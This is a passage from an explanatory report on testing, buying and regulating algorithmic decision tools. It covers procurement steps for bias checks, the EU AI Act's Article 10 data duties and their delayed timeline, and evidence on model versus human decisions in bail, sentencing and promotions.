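The testers also need a way to establish the truth independently of the tool. If guards search only the bags that a scanner flags, they will learn which alerts were false but not which weapons it missed. To find those, testers could have guards search some unflagged bags at random, where the law allows it, or send through volunteers carrying dummy weapons.

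One field study the checklist cites examined Miami's Real Time Crime Center, which supports investigators with surveillance and data tools. The odds of a case being solved were 66% higher when the centre helped than in similar cases without its help. If police would otherwise solve 40% of cases (an invented figure), they would solve about 53% with the centre's help. The researchers accounted for the neighbourhood and type of crime, but detectives may still have turned to the centre when they knew that good footage existed. The share of cases solved also doesn't measure how many people police wrongly arrested, which the checklist counts separately.

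The subcommittee wanted departments to publish their results even if they rejected the tool. As one option for state and local police, it proposed coordinated trials that several agencies could join. It would also let a federal agency skip its own trial if another agency had tested the tool under "substantially similar" conditions. That would save money, but people fall into the portability trap when they decide what counts as similar. The checklist cites published examples of each kind of test, but it doesn't cite any trial of the checklist itself.

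### What a buyer can require

Police forces, hospitals and schools buy most of their software, so they have the most power over it before they sign the contract. Yeung and colleagues divide a purchase into five steps.

| Step | What can go wrong | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The buyer misdescribes the intended use or never discusses what each kind of mistake would cost | Write down who will be affected and how a wrong result would harm them |
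| Choosing a vendor | Bidders have no plan for bias, or the buyer decides on price and speed | Require a bias test and a monitoring plan in every bid, and count them in the decision |
| Development | The training data doesn't match the people the tool will be used on | Check that it does while the vendor is still building the tool |
| Delivery | The acceptance test covers only overall accuracy | Test on varied people and conditions, and have faults fixed under the original contract |
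| Use and maintenance | Staff use the tool for a new decision, trust it too much, or install an update that changes its errors | Keep monitoring errors, and test again after every update |

They also recommend labels that state a model's purpose, limits and error rates for each group, with regular recertification under standards guided by independent parties. A contract could also require someone to keep the code and the list of inputs. Avon and Somerset Police lost theirs, so reviewers could not test two models that had scored children.

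They also recommend that the buying team resemble the people the tool will affect, though the support for this is weaker. They cite general research on diverse teams, but the experiment with programmers suggests that diversity helps because members make different mistakes, not because any group is less biased.

Yeung and colleagues based the five steps on earlier RAND research and conversations with experts, and describe them as a starting point. Five years later, *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (Warren, Ballard and Anderson, 2026), a report for the Council on Criminal Justice, found that the use of AI still outpaced shared standards for evaluating it. The report recommends that agencies stop expanding their use of prediction and risk tools until they have reliable audits, human oversight and a way for people to seek redress.

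None of this helps if the buyer ignores the results, as British police chiefs did when they reversed the higher threshold for face searches.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union is turning some of these practices into legal duties. Its AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education, policing, migration and the courts. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, sets several data management requirements for a system's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market.

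Providers must consider where the data came from, why they were first collected, and how they were labelled and cleaned. Providers must also address their assumptions about what the data are "supposed to measure and represent". A company that used arrests to measure crime would therefore have to address the difference between the two. Providers must also look for possible biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the feedback loops of predictive policing.

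The data must be "sufficiently representative" of the people the provider intends the system to be used on, and must take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. These requirements come close to statistical and contextual regularity, although terms like "sufficiently" leave a lot open to interpretation.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as policing and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. The *AI Act update* from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems used by public authorities.

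The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. So nobody can yet say how well Article 10 works.

Providers also need sensitive data for some tests, such as people's ethnicity to compare error rates between ethnic groups, and EU law restricts the use of such data. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) examines the exception for this purpose in the original Article 10. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moved the exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to systems that are not high-risk, without requiring their makers to look for bias. The exception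 applies only when other data, including artificial or anonymised data, is not enough. Providers must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias, which could make it harder to repeat the test after the next update.

Under the Act, a company that turns another firm's general-purpose system into a high-risk one also takes on the provider's duties. The original provider must then tell the company about known limitations and give it access for testing, unless the provider had clearly ruled out such a use. But the Act doesn't govern how police use these tools in Britain or the United States, where most of the police cases described here took place.

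### A flawed model or an unaided person

When an organisation rejects a biased model, people usually make the decision without one, and they may be biased too. Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, considered using models to help make decisions such as promotions in the US military. They warned that the models could be biased, but did not think leaving the decisions entirely to people would be better, because an organisation can audit and constrain a model.

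A tester can give a model 10,000 pairs of candidates who differ only in sex and see how often its answer changes. A promotion board given the same test would get tired or guess its purpose. Researchers test employers by sending them matched CVs, but this takes much longer and usually measures an average over many employers. A model is also easier to correct than doctors' habits, which no update can change all at once. The makers of the hospital software removed most of its measured bias by changing the label it was trained to predict.

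The same uniformity can make a model's mistakes worse. If one doctor misjudges a patient, the patient can see another, but a second hospital may use the same software. Being able to audit a model helps only if somebody does it, with access to the model and to reliable records of what happened to people. The auditors must also measure the right thing, since the hospital software looked fair when auditors compared its predictions with costs. The organisation also has to decide what it means by fairness. Cabreros and colleagues found that the Defense Department's policies were mostly too vague to turn into a mathematical test. They add that enforcing one kind of fairness typically means violating another and losing some accuracy.

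Whether a model makes better decisions than people also depends on how people use it. In "Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues simulated bail decisions in New York City and estimated that following a model's ranking of defendants could reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime, while reducing racial disparities. The model made the decisions in this simulation, but real judges can overrule a model's recommendations.

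Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied what happened when Virginia judges received sentencing risk scores. The scores influenced sentences, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants, even though young defendants tend to have high scores. The judges did this because courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. An auditor who measured only reoffending would count that leniency as a mistake.
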